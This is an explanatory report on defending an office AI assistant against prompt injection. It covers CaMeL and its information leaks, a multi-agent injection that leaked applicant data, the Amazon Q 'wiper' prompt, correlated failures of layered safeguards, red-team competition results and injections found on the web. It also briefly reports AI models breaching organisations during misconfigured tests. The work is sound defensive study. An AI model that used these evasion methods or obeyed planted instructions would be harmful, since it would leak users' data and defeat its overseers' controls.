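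Suppose an employee's AI assistant asks her to approve each of the 40 messages it sends a day. Over 220 working days she receives 8,800 requests, which take about 49 hours to review at 20 seconds each. If one is hostile, she has to notice it among 8,799 ordinary ones. If the assistant asks only about the two messages a day that go to new addresses, she receives 440 requests and spends less than two and a half hours on them. She is more likely to read those carefully, but the firm then needs another safeguard for mail to known addresses.

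Even a careful employee can approve the wrong thing if the screen doesn't show her what will happen. For example, a misled assistant can hide stolen data in a message as invisible characters. The approval screen for the company assistant should therefore remove these characters, show the full recipient address and name the files used to write the message. Approval is a weaker safeguard for computer commands, because most office workers can't tell what a command does.

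Security bulletins for Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant, document two other ways around approval. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) describes file-search and file-reading commands that could run without human confirmation, so a user who opened a malicious file with one of them was never asked to approve it. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), once a user agreed to trust a project folder, commands in its configuration files could run automatically, though the user might never have seen them. Both are design failures that would have exposed even a fully alert user.

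### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

If software can show that outside text didn't determine an action, the employee has fewer actions to approve. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a Google DeepMind design by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), tries to do this. It uses the familiar split between a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text, and a privileged model, which has access to the tools.

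Suppose an employee asks the company assistant to tell a supplier when its order will arrive. With CaMeL, the work would go like this:

1. The privileged model receives the employee's request and the tool descriptions, but no mail or files. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the supplier's latest email, extracts the order number, looks up the delivery date and sends the date to the address the firm has on record.
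2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the email and gives it to the quarantined model. That model returns an order number in a fixed format. The program stores it as a variable, and the privileged model never sees it.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value calculated from other values inherits their restrictions. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, although they describe data, whereas the capabilities in Hardy's compiler gave access to files.
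4. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies the firm's rules to the labels. One rule might allow an email only if its recipient may read everything in it.

If the supplier's email contains an instruction to send a contract, it reaches only the quarantined model. The program has no step that opens contracts, and the quarantined model's output cannot add one.

The attacker may still be able to change a value. If the hostile text made the quarantined model return a rival's order number, the program would look up the rival's delivery date, but the rule would block the email because the supplier may not read that date. The labels are needed because separating the two models protects only the choice of actions. If the quarantined model instead returned the number of another order from the same supplier, no rule would block the email and the supplier would get the wrong date, because CaMeL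 can't determine whether permitted information is correct.

### Task completion and cost

Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with optional injections. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL did substantially better there than spotlighting and sandwiching, with a comparatively modest loss of completed tasks. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL and another system-level defence, DRIFT, on five models, using fixed attacks and attacks generated for the test. Few attacks succeeded, but the agents also completed fewer tasks.

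CaMeL's security rules can block many legitimate tasks. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 97 AgentDojo tasks that contained no attacks. It completed 49. In 22 of the others, the model's plan would have failed even without the security rules. The rules blocked most of the remaining 26. CaMeL did best on office tasks, completing 28 of 40, and worst on messaging, completing 6 of 21.

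One of Nikolaou and colleagues' examples shows why a legitimate task can fail. A user wants to send Bob a message, and the program finds his address in a discussion channel. Other people can write in that channel, so an attacker could have posted a false address, and a rule that requires a trusted recipient blocks the message. The program could look Bob up in the staff directory instead, if one exists and lists him.

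The data rules seem to reduce task completion more than separating the two models does, at least in banking. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the share of banking tasks it completed. A firm that switched the checks off to complete more tasks would lose the protection against altered values, which are the main danger when the task is a payment.

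CaMeL is also significantly slower than defences that only filter or mark the prompt, according to *ToolFence* (2026). The privileged model has to write a program and rewrite it after errors, and each piece of untrusted text may need another call to the quarantined model. A short delay hardly matters when replying to a supplier, but it would matter more in a live chat with customers.

Better models should lose fewer completed tasks because they write better programs. Peters-Gill and colleagues found this trend across five models in their extension of CaMeL, with only a modest loss for the strongest. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, so its result of 49 out of 97 is probably worse than a firm would get from a leading model. But better planning won't remove all of the loss, because some honest requests depend on what an outsider wrote.

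### Gaps in the guarantee

CaMeL offers stronger protection than a filter because it doesn't have to recognise hostile text. That protection depends on its labels following the data everywhere, and Garby and colleagues found two places where they don't.

CaMeL can leak private information when a program skips a step. Suppose a variable starts as "true", and the program changes it to "false" unless an account balance exceeds a threshold. If the balance is high, the program skips the change. CaMeL updates labels only on the branch that the program takes, so the variable keeps its public label even though its value reveals that the balance is high. No rule then blocks the program from sending an email that depends on this variable.

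The second comes from retries. When CaMeL's rules block a program, ordinary Python code outside the tracked system starts another attempt. Whether the rules block an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal the answer to one yes-or-no question. Twenty answers can identify one value among about a million (2²⁰), enough to cover most salaries to the nearest pound.

These leaks are flaws in the guarantee, but an outside attacker would probably find them hard to exploit. The privileged model doesn't read the supplier's email, so the attacker would need the model to write a program with the exploitable pattern for some other reason. *Operationalizing CaMeL* criticizes the choice of Python more broadly, because the language's flexible types and error handling make it difficult to prove in advance where information can flow.

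Garby and colleagues' alternative is a small programming language in which every operation carries labels forward. To treat untrusted data as trusted, a developer has to include an explicit step that a reviewer can find. They give a computer-checked proof that untrusted data can't influence trusted results without such a step, but the proof doesn't cover what someone could learn from whether a program finishes. Their agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacked runs (99.8 per cent) on the banking tasks and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks. They tested only banking, so it isn't clear how well the agent would handle the looser requests people make in an office.

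#### When one agent instructs another

Peters-Gill and colleagues found a more practical problem in October 2026. Firms increasingly divide work among several agents, with one agent instructing the rest. The researchers built a system with three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. They had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address.

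The database agent and the coordinating agent both safely handled the planted text as data. But the coordinating agent then included the summary in its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as trusted, so its privileged model read the planted text and added the email to its program. The applicants' data leaked even though every agent had followed CaMeL's separation of plan and data.

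The demonstration was run without data rules. A rule requiring a trusted recipient might not have helped, because the last agent treated everything in the request, including the outside address, as coming from its user. A fixed list of approved addresses would have stopped the email no matter what source the agent attributed the address to.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels, so that data keeps its labels when it passes between agents. In their tests, 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. The drop from 0.2 per cent to zero is small. The demonstration is stronger evidence for separate channels, because an attacker who knows about the weakness could target it every time.

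#### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeL checks each tool call when the program reaches it, so a program can do most of its work before a rule stops it. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole program before it runs. It maps the program's possible sequences of steps and checks them against rules about order, such as "get approval before isolating a computer". If a sequence breaks a rule, the privileged model receives that sequence and tries to repair the program.

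In the company assistant, CaMeLoT could reject any plan that emails a new address without an approval step, or one that opens a purchase order and never closes it. CaMeL has no natural way to express the second rule, since no single tool call breaks it. Nikolaou and colleagues could reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 rules for AgentDojo as checks made before the program runs. The other six depend on facts that can change during the run, such as who has access to a shared file, so CaMeLoT still needs CaMeL's checks. CaMeLoT can also reject safe programs, because it simplifies loops and checks some sequences of tool calls that would never happen.

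### Simpler designs for narrower tasks

A firm may not need CaMeL if it can give the assistant a narrower job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns based on the principle that untrusted input must not be able to trigger any consequential action once an agent has read it. CaMeL is an example of the pattern in which a model writes a program. That pattern extends another, which separates the work between two models, and the remaining four are simpler.

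| Pattern | How the company assistant could use it | What an attacker could still do | What the firm gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list, such as "send order status", and never reads the result | Nothing through fetched mail, because the model doesn't read it | Summaries and answers in free text |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it opens any mail | Change the text of a reply or the values passed to a tool | Plans that change with what the mail contains |
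| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each attachment and returns only whether it is an invoice | Get one attachment wrongly classified | Tasks that require comparing documents |
| Context minimisation | The software turns a request into a database query, then deletes the request before the model writes its answer | Change the query itself | Details of the request that would have improved the answer |

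The first three protect mainly against hostile documents, while context minimisation protects mainly against hostile users. Context minimisation would be more useful in a public chatbot than in the company assistant, whose users already have access to the files.

For an email and calendar assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues favour planning in advance or separating the models. They expect little loss of usefulness, because outside text should rarely determine which actions the assistant takes. CaMeL's score of 28 out of 40 on office tasks suggests this is optimistic for small models. In one of their own examples, an employee asks the assistant to reply to an email with whatever information the sender wants. The plan can fix the steps (read, search, reply), but the email determines what the assistant searches for, so a hostile sender could ask for something confidential. The firm still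 has to limit which files the search covers.

Map-reduce is worth using more widely than it first appears. Suppose an assistant collects this month's invoices from 300 attachments. If one model call reads them all, a single hostile file can affect how the model treats the other 299. If a separate call reads each file and can return only "yes" or "no", the hostile file can at worst add itself to the list. An attacker could achieve much the same by sending a fake invoice, which the accounts department should already be checking for.

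These patterns suit tasks that a firm can describe in advance. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees as long as it and its defences rely on current language models. A firm could therefore run several narrow assistants instead of a general one, though employees would have to know which to use and some requests would fit none of them.

### When the hostile prompt comes with the software

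All of these designs rely on the developer's instructions and the code that enforces the rules. An attacker who can change the software before the firm installs it can add hostile text to those instructions or remove the rules. In July 2025 someone planted a hostile prompt in the Amazon Q Developer extension for the Visual Studio Code editor.

SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* reports that a person claiming responsibility said they had proposed a change to the extension's public code on 13 July and then received administrator credentials. Amazon released the altered version, 1.84.0, on 17 July. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reports that the added text was an instruction for the assistant to wipe users' computers.

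AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the breach to an access token in the system that builds the software. The token had broader permissions than it needed, which let the attacker add code to the extension's repository. The release process then included that code automatically. AWS found that a syntax error had prevented the code from running, so it changed nothing in customers' systems. The company revoked the token, removed the code and issued version 1.85.0.

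It was luck that a syntax error kept the code from working. If it had worked, a filter on users' messages or retrieved documents would have missed the hostile text, which arrived inside the product. Checking that the release came from Amazon wouldn't have helped either, because it was a real Amazon release. A token with narrower permissions could have stopped the attacker before the release, as could a rule that a reviewer approve every change to the shipped code.

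Customers could have limited the damage without knowing about the breach. An assistant in a sandbox with a copy of one project can delete only that copy, and a cloud account without permission to delete servers can't delete them, whoever wrote the prompt. Waiting a week to install routine updates would also have avoided version 1.84.0, because AWS published its bulletin on 23 July, six days after the release. The same delay would leave known flaws open for longer, so firms need a faster process for urgent security fixes.

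Isolation can also fail without any hostile prompt. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, Anadolu Agency reported.

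## How much protection do the layers give together, and how is that tested?

Suppose the company assistant has three layers against hostile email: a filter on incoming mail, a second model that reviews each tool call, and a DLP check on outgoing messages. Tested alone, each misses 10 per cent of attacks. If their failures are independent, the share of attacks that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent.

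But a malicious email that gets past one layer may be more likely than most to get past the next. If the first layer misses 10 per cent of malicious emails, the second misses 60 per cent of those that passed the first, and the third misses 80 per cent of those that passed both, then 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 4.8 per cent get past all three.

| Out of 1,000 hostile emails | Independent failures | Linked failures |
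|---|---|---|
| Pass the mail filter | 100 | 100 |
| Also pass the review of tool calls | 10 | 60 |
| Also pass the DLP check | 1 | 48 |

Testing each layer alone can't distinguish these two cases. The second layer could miss 60 of the 100 emails that passed the filter and 40 of the 900 that the filter caught, and its total would still be 100 missed out of 1,000.

### Which layers work against which attack

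Darapaneni and colleagues run this calculation for an assistant that helps insurance staff with claims. They chose the detection rates themselves, so the results illustrate the method and don't measure any product's performance. The table gives the share of attacks that still succeed as the firm adds layers.

| Attack | Model alone | Plus a filter on the user's message | Plus an output filter | Plus a control aimed at this attack |
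|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 40% | 12% | 6% | None added |
| Indirect injection | 80% | 76% | 42% | 4.2%, with a separate model to read documents |
| Fetching a file the user may not open | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2%, with an access check on each document |

The first filter gives almost no protection against indirect injection because it checks only what the user types. The company assistant's filter would do better, since it reads the supplier's email. In this model, the two filters also wrongly block 4.9 per cent of legitimate requests, and this happens every day, even when no one is attacking.

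A permission doesn't really have a miss rate. The block on payroll files stops every attempt to open them through the assistant's account but doesn't protect contracts. An attacker who knows about the block will target the contracts, so an average over both targets would make the firm look safer than it is. The firm should do the calculation separately for each kind of harm.

### Why similar layers fail together

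Darapaneni and colleagues expect layers from the same model family to fail on the same text. Two classifiers can also both miss attacks in the same language, such as Telugu written in Latin script. Even the separate reading model can fail if an attack passes through the channel between it and the main model.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often such failures coincide. The test used 560 agent actions that a safeguard should block, such as deleting a production database. Two LLM judges, both Claude models, each missed 10.5 per cent of them. If their misses had been independent, both judges would have missed the same action in 1.1 per cent of cases, but they did so in 5.2 per cent (29 actions). When one judge missed an action, the other missed it about half the time, not far from the 60 per cent in the example above.

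Yang also tested a layer of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in the text of an action. The layer missed 13.4 per cent on its own. Combined with one of the judges, it missed 1.3 per cent, close to the 1.4 per cent expected if their misses were independent.

To compare such pairs, Yang calculates how many independent layers would give the same result:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(average miss rate of one layer)

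The average here is the geometric mean. For the two judges, ln 0.052 ÷ ln 0.105 gives about 1.3 equivalent layers, so the second judge added much less than a full layer. Pairs of judges gave 1.2 to 1.6 equivalent layers, and combining the rules with one judge gave 1.8 to 2.1.

These results come from too small a sample to establish that rules and judges are independent. The tests also didn't include attacks adapted to the safeguards, and someone who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches. The rule layer missed 52.9 per cent of one set of actions, mostly involving cloud systems that the rules didn't cover, and a layer with that miss rate adds little protection even if it is independent.

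Yang found no clear advantage in buying the second judge from another supplier. One likely reason is that some attacks are hard for any model to recognise. Depending on the method, this shared difficulty explained between 32 and 62 per cent of the judges' excess joint failures.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found a similar pattern in seven safeguards against jailbreaks. They attacked each one separately and recorded which of 100 harmful requests got through. For comparison, they ran the same attack twice on a model with no safeguards. The two runs succeeded on many of the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62, because some requests are easier to get answered. No pair of safeguards had a measurably higher correlation. The models were small and several years old, so the exact figure may not apply to current ones.

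A permission limit, such as the block on payroll files, avoids both sources of shared failure because it doesn't interpret the email. It can still fail, for example if an administrator gives the assistant's account too much access, but an attacker can't cause that mistake by rewriting an email.

### What happens when the attacker keeps trying

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

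| Attempts | p = 0.1% | p = 4.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 38.9% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 99.3% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | Almost 100% |

With linked layers, the attacker reaches a 63 per cent chance after only about 20 attempts.

Real attempts are rarely independent. A filter that blocks an email will usually block an identical copy, so sending the same text 1,000 times may be little more effective than sending it once, and the formula then overstates the risk. It understates the risk if the attacker learns from each failure, because p rises over time. Some targets may also resist every attack the attacker knows, while others fail quickly.

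A rate limit reduces k. If the assistant reads at most five emails a day from any new sender, one sender needs 200 days to make 1,000 attempts, but an attacker with 100 addresses needs only two days. The firm could instead cap the total number of emails from all new senders, but an attacker could then fill the quota and block emails from genuine new suppliers.

Detection reduces k by ending the attack early. Suppose each failed attempt has a probability d of getting the attacker blocked for good. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is then

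p ÷ (p + d − pd)

With d = 5 per cent, the attacker's chance of success is about 2 per cent when p is 0.1 per cent and about 50 per cent when p is 4.8 per cent. Detection therefore helps most when the other layers are strong. It also has to do more than block an address, because an attacker who came back under 50 new names, with a 2 per cent chance each time, would succeed about 63 per cent of the time. Neither limit affects an attacker who practises on a rented copy of the same model and sends only the finished email.

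### Testing the whole system

A fixed test set is a collection of known attacks that the firm runs against the complete assistant. Running it takes little effort, so the firm can repeat it after every update to check whether something has broken. But it is a poor measure of how well the assistant resists an attacker who adapts, as the attacks on twelve published defences showed.

Red teams, people or programs that attack a system on its owner's behalf, can adapt their attacks. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes an automated red team that uses several kinds of attack. One uses the system's internal probability scores to judge whether a change brings the attack closer to success, while another uses only the text the system returns. The second is closer to what an outsider who emails the company assistant could do, though the outsider may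 not get a reply.

A red team may find nothing because its attacks are weak. *GreyZone* (2026) therefore tests automated red-teaming services, using 10 agent applications and 46 scenarios. It checks the application's records for evidence that an attack broke the security policy. Its first evaluation covers one service on two applications, so firms can't yet use it to decide which service to buy.

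Even a long run of failed attacks leaves some doubt about a system's security. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts to attack an AI assistant failed. He credits developers' training of their models with making injection much harder, but still advises against using a system in which an injection could do irreversible damage. If the 6,000 attempts had been independent, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.05 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). At that rate, the chance of at least one success in another 1,000 attempts would be 39 per cent, and higher for a more skilled attacker.

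#### Removing one layer

Testers can find out what a layer contributes by switching it off and attacking the system again. In the opening example with linked failures, removing the DLP check would raise the number of successful emails from 48 to 60 per 1,000. The check catches 90 per cent of attacks by itself, but in this combination it stops only 12 more per 1,000.

Yang found a more extreme case, in which extra rules for cloud systems cut the rule layer's own miss rate by a fifth but stopped nothing that three judges had all missed. A firm that tested only the rule layer would have paid for the extra rules without seeing that they added no protection overall.

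Testers also have to decide whether a case that a safeguard refers to a person counts as a catch or a miss. One of Yang's judges referred 47 of the 560 actions for human review. Its miss rate was 1.4 per cent if these referrals counted as catches and 9.8 per cent if they counted as misses. A firm with nobody to review the referrals should use the second figure.

The order of the layers can matter too, because one layer may change the text that the next one checks. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared predictions based on single-layer tests with results from the assembled system. Wherever the data allowed a comparison, more attacks succeeded than predicted. The system also refused 83 per cent of harmless test requests, compared with a predicted 60 per cent. A firm relying on these predictions would therefore overestimate both the system's security and its usefulness.

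Testers can check the later layers without a successful injection by assuming that the model has already failed and submitting harmful tool calls directly. For example, they can request to open a payroll file or send a contract to an unknown address. If the permissions work, both requests fail. This test takes minutes and doesn't depend on how well the testers write hostile emails.

### A competition with 272,000 attempts

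*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that Gray Swan held with a $40,000 prize fund. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. The partners included the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, a centre within NIST.

The competition had 41 scenarios, in which agents used tools, wrote code or controlled a computer's screen. In one, a user asked for a summary of urgent emails, and the participant controlled the text of a marketing email in the inbox. The participant tried to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. In most scenarios, a language model also checked that the agent's answer gave no sign of the action.

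Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2 per cent of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so the participants weren't running out of ideas by the end.

These rates are lower than the rates of harmful action because an attack must also be concealed to count as a success. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, but its answer met the other conditions in only about half of those cases. Opus 4.5's answer met them in about 24 per cent of the cases where it took the harmful action, which implies that it took the action in roughly 2 per cent of attempts, four times its published rate. The rates of harmful action are more relevant to a firm that wants to know how often a contract might be leaked.

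Results for individual scenarios also show why the formula for repeated attempts needs care. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts in the 37 scenarios that counted. If participants had divided these evenly and each attempt had the same 0.5 per cent chance of success, they would have broken about 80 per cent of the scenarios. They broke 13, or 35 per cent. Participants may have concentrated on some scenarios, which would explain part of the gap, but some scenarios were probably also much harder to break than others.

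Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5, the most robust model, and reran them on the other models. The success rate ranged from 44 to 81 per cent, depending on the model. Attacks that worked on the least robust models seldom worked on the most robust. An attacker who doesn't know which model a firm uses would therefore do best to develop attacks on a robust one.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could read the earlier conversation and knew which action to aim for. That is reasonable for an average attacker, but an expert could do better, because the rates average over people of very different skill and a few participants produced a large share of the successes. Several developers of the tested models also sponsored the competition and helped write the paper. The organisers hid the models' names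 from participants, which makes it less likely that anyone favoured or targeted a particular company.

The competition tested models without the filters and permissions a firm would add, so it measured only one layer. Gray Swan has repeated it several times, most recently in August 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes another three-week contest with prizes for attacks on production agent harnesses, the software that surrounds a model in a working product. The contest's results should be more useful for judging complete systems.

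### Attacks outside the laboratory

Researchers have found thousands of injections on the public web, though most are crude and many aren't malicious. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of 1.2 billion web addresses that confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, about eight pages in every million. Site operators had placed 81 per cent of them on their own sites. Two further sources brought the total to about 15,400 injections, 95 per cent of which came from 54 templates. About 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content, 3,000 to identify AI bots and 1,500 to improve somebody's reputation.

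To test whether injections found in pages work, Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing them. Smaller models followed the hidden instructions in up to 8 per cent of trials when they received the page as plain text. When the input kept the page's structure, the rate fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 per cent. Following the instructions was not necessarily harmful, since the most common template only asked for random numbers.

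In April 2026 Google reported on its own search of the same public web archive. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses and instructions meant to keep AI agents away. A small number tried to steal data, and several tried to delete files, but Google considered them unsophisticated and unlikely to succeed. Malicious cases increased by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no absolute number, so the increase could be a handful of pages or several hundred.

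Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, published more worrying examples in March 2026. One scam page advertising "military glasses" contained 24 injection attempts meant to get an AI ad reviewer to approve it. Other pages contained instructions for agents to buy running shoes or send $5,000 through PayPal. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found. The campaigns' operators pushed fake sites up the search rankings so that AI agents would be more likely to read them.

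Unit 42 concludes that criminals are "actively" weaponising indirect injection. The evidence supports this only if attempts count. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled a deployed AI ad reviewer, and it rates severity by the attacker's intent, not the outcome. A line on a personal website telling an AI to delete its database therefore counts as critical. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells products against these attacks.

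The attempts found so far may seem unsophisticated partly because of how researchers searched for them. Google and Khodayari and colleagues both began with known phrases, such as instructions to ignore earlier instructions, so they would have missed hostile text that avoided those phrases. Neither could search private mail, so they would also have missed a plausible email sent to one employee to get a contract from the company assistant. These studies show that people are trying indirect injection and that most public attempts are poor, but they provide very little evidence about targeted attacks on firms.

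### How generative AI makes attempts cheaper

An attacker can use a language model to write and revise hostile text, which makes many attempts affordable. Suppose an attempt costs £2 when a person writes it and 2 pence when a model does. A budget of £20 then buys 10 attempts by a person or 1,000 by a model. If each attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 1 to 63 per cent.

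Using a language model to write attacks can also raise their success rate. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, the best safeguard let through 3 per cent of harmful requests when an automated search combined fixed sentences into attacks. It let through 19 per cent when a language model rewrote its own attacks, using one-thirtieth of the search budget.

In a search of the web, Google found an elaborate injection that an automated search-marketing tool seemed to have written and inserted into a website to promote a business. The text alone doesn't prove that the tool used a language model. Google also says that attackers have begun to automate their work with AI agents, and it expects injection attempts to grow in number and sophistication.

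### Detecting an attack and recovering from it

If a hostile email gets past the safeguards and the company assistant sends a contract to a stranger, the employee may notice nothing, since the assistant's answer can look normal. The firm therefore needs a log of what entered the prompt, which tools the model called and with what values, the result of each safeguard's check, and who approved the action. The log should also record the versions of the model and filters, because an update could change how they respond to the same email.

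Few people will read such a log unless something prompts them to, and Dziemian and colleagues consider agents' logs too long and complex for users to inspect effectively. Software should therefore watch for specific events and alert someone when, for example, the assistant sends a labelled file to a new address or makes several forbidden requests in a row. The firm can also plant a decoy, such as a false contract, and set an alert for any attempt to open it. No task requires the decoy, so this alert should cause few false alarms.

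The faster staff respond, the less the attacker gets. A misled assistant that sends a message every ten seconds sends 30 in five minutes and 360 in an hour. Staff should first revoke the assistant's credentials, which stops further access to mail and files even if the model is still following the attacker's instructions. Short-lived keys alone are not enough, because the software may renew them automatically. Staff also have to cancel the assistant's permission to request new keys and end its open sessions in connected services. If the assistant has its own account, the employee can keep working.

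Staff should then save the log and a copy of the email before they delete anything. They can use these to search for the same text in other mailboxes, the file index and the assistant's memory, and to list every action that followed it. They can cancel a false order or restore a deleted file. They can't retrieve the contract, but they can ask the recipient to delete it and can work out how its disclosure could harm the firm.

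Before switching the assistant back on, the firm has to find out which layers failed and repair at least one that doesn't depend on recognising the email. Blocking the sender or the exact wording would stop only that version of the attack. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, argues that a company can't solve indirect injection once and move on. The firm should therefore add the email to its fixed test set, have a red team write variations on it, and run them against the complete repaired system.

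## Who is responsible, and what do laws and standards require?

After an incident, someone has to decide whether the company assistant is safe enough to switch back on. If the firm hasn't named that person in advance, the decision may fall to the person who most wants the purchasing department working again. The firm also depends on other organisations because it didn't train the assistant's model.

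### Dividing the duties

| Party | What it should do | What it can't do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to resist injection, publish test results and announce updates | Decide which files and tools a customer connects |
| Application builder | Control how text enters the prompt, enforce permissions in code and keep logs | Guarantee how the model will treat a hostile text |
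| Deploying organisation | Choose the data, tools and users, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and respond to incidents | Inspect the model's training |
| User | Use approved tools, read what they approve and report odd behaviour | See everything in the prompt |

One company can have two of these roles. The firm in the example wrote its own system prompt, so it is both the application builder and the deploying organisation. A firm that buys a finished product has less control. For instance, Microsoft's customers could limit which files Copilot searched, but only Microsoft could fix the EchoLeak vulnerability.

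Batzolis and colleagues describe how primary accountability passes from the provider to the deployer when an organisation puts a system to use. The deployer typically can't see the earlier decisions about data and training, so it can meet every later requirement while relying on choices that nobody outside the developer has verified. A contract can close part of this gap. The deployer could ask for the results of adaptive attacks on the model, advance notice of updates and a deadline for reporting incidents.

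The employee should carry the smallest share of responsibility. She can check a recipient's address before she approves a message, but she can't see hidden text in an email. If the firm blamed her for everything the assistant did with her access, she would also have a reason to keep quiet when something went wrong.

In a comment to Infosecurity Magazine, Steve Wilson of Exabeam compares defending AI agents to defending the people inside an organisation, who can also be manipulated or confused. The comparison is useful for planning safeguards but not for assigning blame. A firm can hold an employee to account but not software, so each agent needs a named human owner.

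### Who decides what about the company assistant?

The firm could divide the main decisions like this:

| Decision | Who makes it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Change the system prompt | The assistant's owner, after a security review | The person who wrote the change can't release it |
| Grant a tool | The head of security and the owner of the system that the tool reaches | The grant expires unless someone renews it |
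| Open a data source | The department that owns the data, such as finance for payment rules | The owner can withdraw access at any time |
| Accept the residual risk | A senior manager whose budget would bear the loss | The manager signs a written decision with a review date |
| Switch the assistant off | Anyone on security duty, without asking | Only the manager who accepted the risk can approve a restart |

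Software has to enforce the rule on prompt changes, because xAI's review process did not stop someone from changing Grok's prompt in May 2025. The release system could refuse any version that a second person has not approved. Small edits need review too, because a developer who adds "answer suppliers' questions fully" to stop complaints about curt replies may also make the assistant more likely to disclose prices. The fixed test set should therefore run on every change before release. In an emergency, staff could restore an earlier approved version without waiting for a review.

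David C recommends granting tools under the rule that a model's privileges drop to those of any party whose information it processes. The rule came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. It limits tools the way Ravia's rule limits files, so the head of security has to ask who can write into the prompt as well as what the tool does.

The off switch needs looser rules than the others because the firm could lose a contract if a shutdown is delayed, whereas an unnecessary shutdown usually disrupts work for only a few hours. People will still hesitate to use it if the purchasing department can't work without the assistant, so the firm should practise a shutdown and keep a manual way to answer urgent mail.

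### Records that let an investigator reconstruct an action

The firm needs an inventory of its models, tools and data sources, with an owner for each. Many organisations seem to lack one. TechInformed's *CIS extends security controls to AI agents and MCP access* cites a Cloud Security Alliance study in which 54 per cent of organisations reported between one and 100 unsanctioned agents, and only 31 per cent had formally adopted a policy for governing agents. The 54 per cent figure may be too low, because organisations can report only the unsanctioned agents they have found.

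Each version of the system prompt, tool descriptions and model settings should have a number, an author, an approver and a release date. The model's own version is harder to record because, as CIS's *Securing the AI Ecosystem Begins at the Model Layer* points out, providers sometimes update models without announcing it.

Suppose a contract reached a stranger by email. The mail server's log would show that the AI assistant's account sent it, but an investigator would also need to find out whose text led to that message. Darapaneni and colleagues call the record needed to trace this "decision–action lineage". It follows the source data through retrieval, inference, decision and action to the effect, with an entry for every handoff between agents. In this case, it might start with a supplier's email, then show a file search, the contract it found, the mail tool and an employee's approval. These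 entries often come from different systems, so one identification number has to link them all.

Only by checking the log can the investigator establish what the assistant did on 14 October. Running the prompt again can show that an email can mislead the assistant, but not what happened that day, because the model may answer the same text differently or the provider may have replaced the model.

Firms have little agreed guidance on how detailed these records should be. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) summarises feedback on the agency's draft Cyber AI Profile, including a suggestion to agree minimum standards for monitoring data, lists of configurations, records of provenance and agents' privileges.

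### Full logs against data minimisation

David C advises firms to log enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output. Storage is rarely an obstacle. If 200 employees each make 50 requests a day, and each prompt and its answer together take up 40 kilobytes, the firm collects 400 megabytes a day, or 88 gigabytes over 220 working days, which would fit on an ordinary laptop.

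But these logs contain salaries, private messages and the details of outsiders who never used the assistant. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation may process only the personal data it needs for its purpose and may keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. Investigating attacks is a legitimate purpose, but it doesn't justify keeping every prompt forever. A complete log would also be a valuable target for thieves, because it gathers in one place material that the firm otherwise keeps behind separate permissions.

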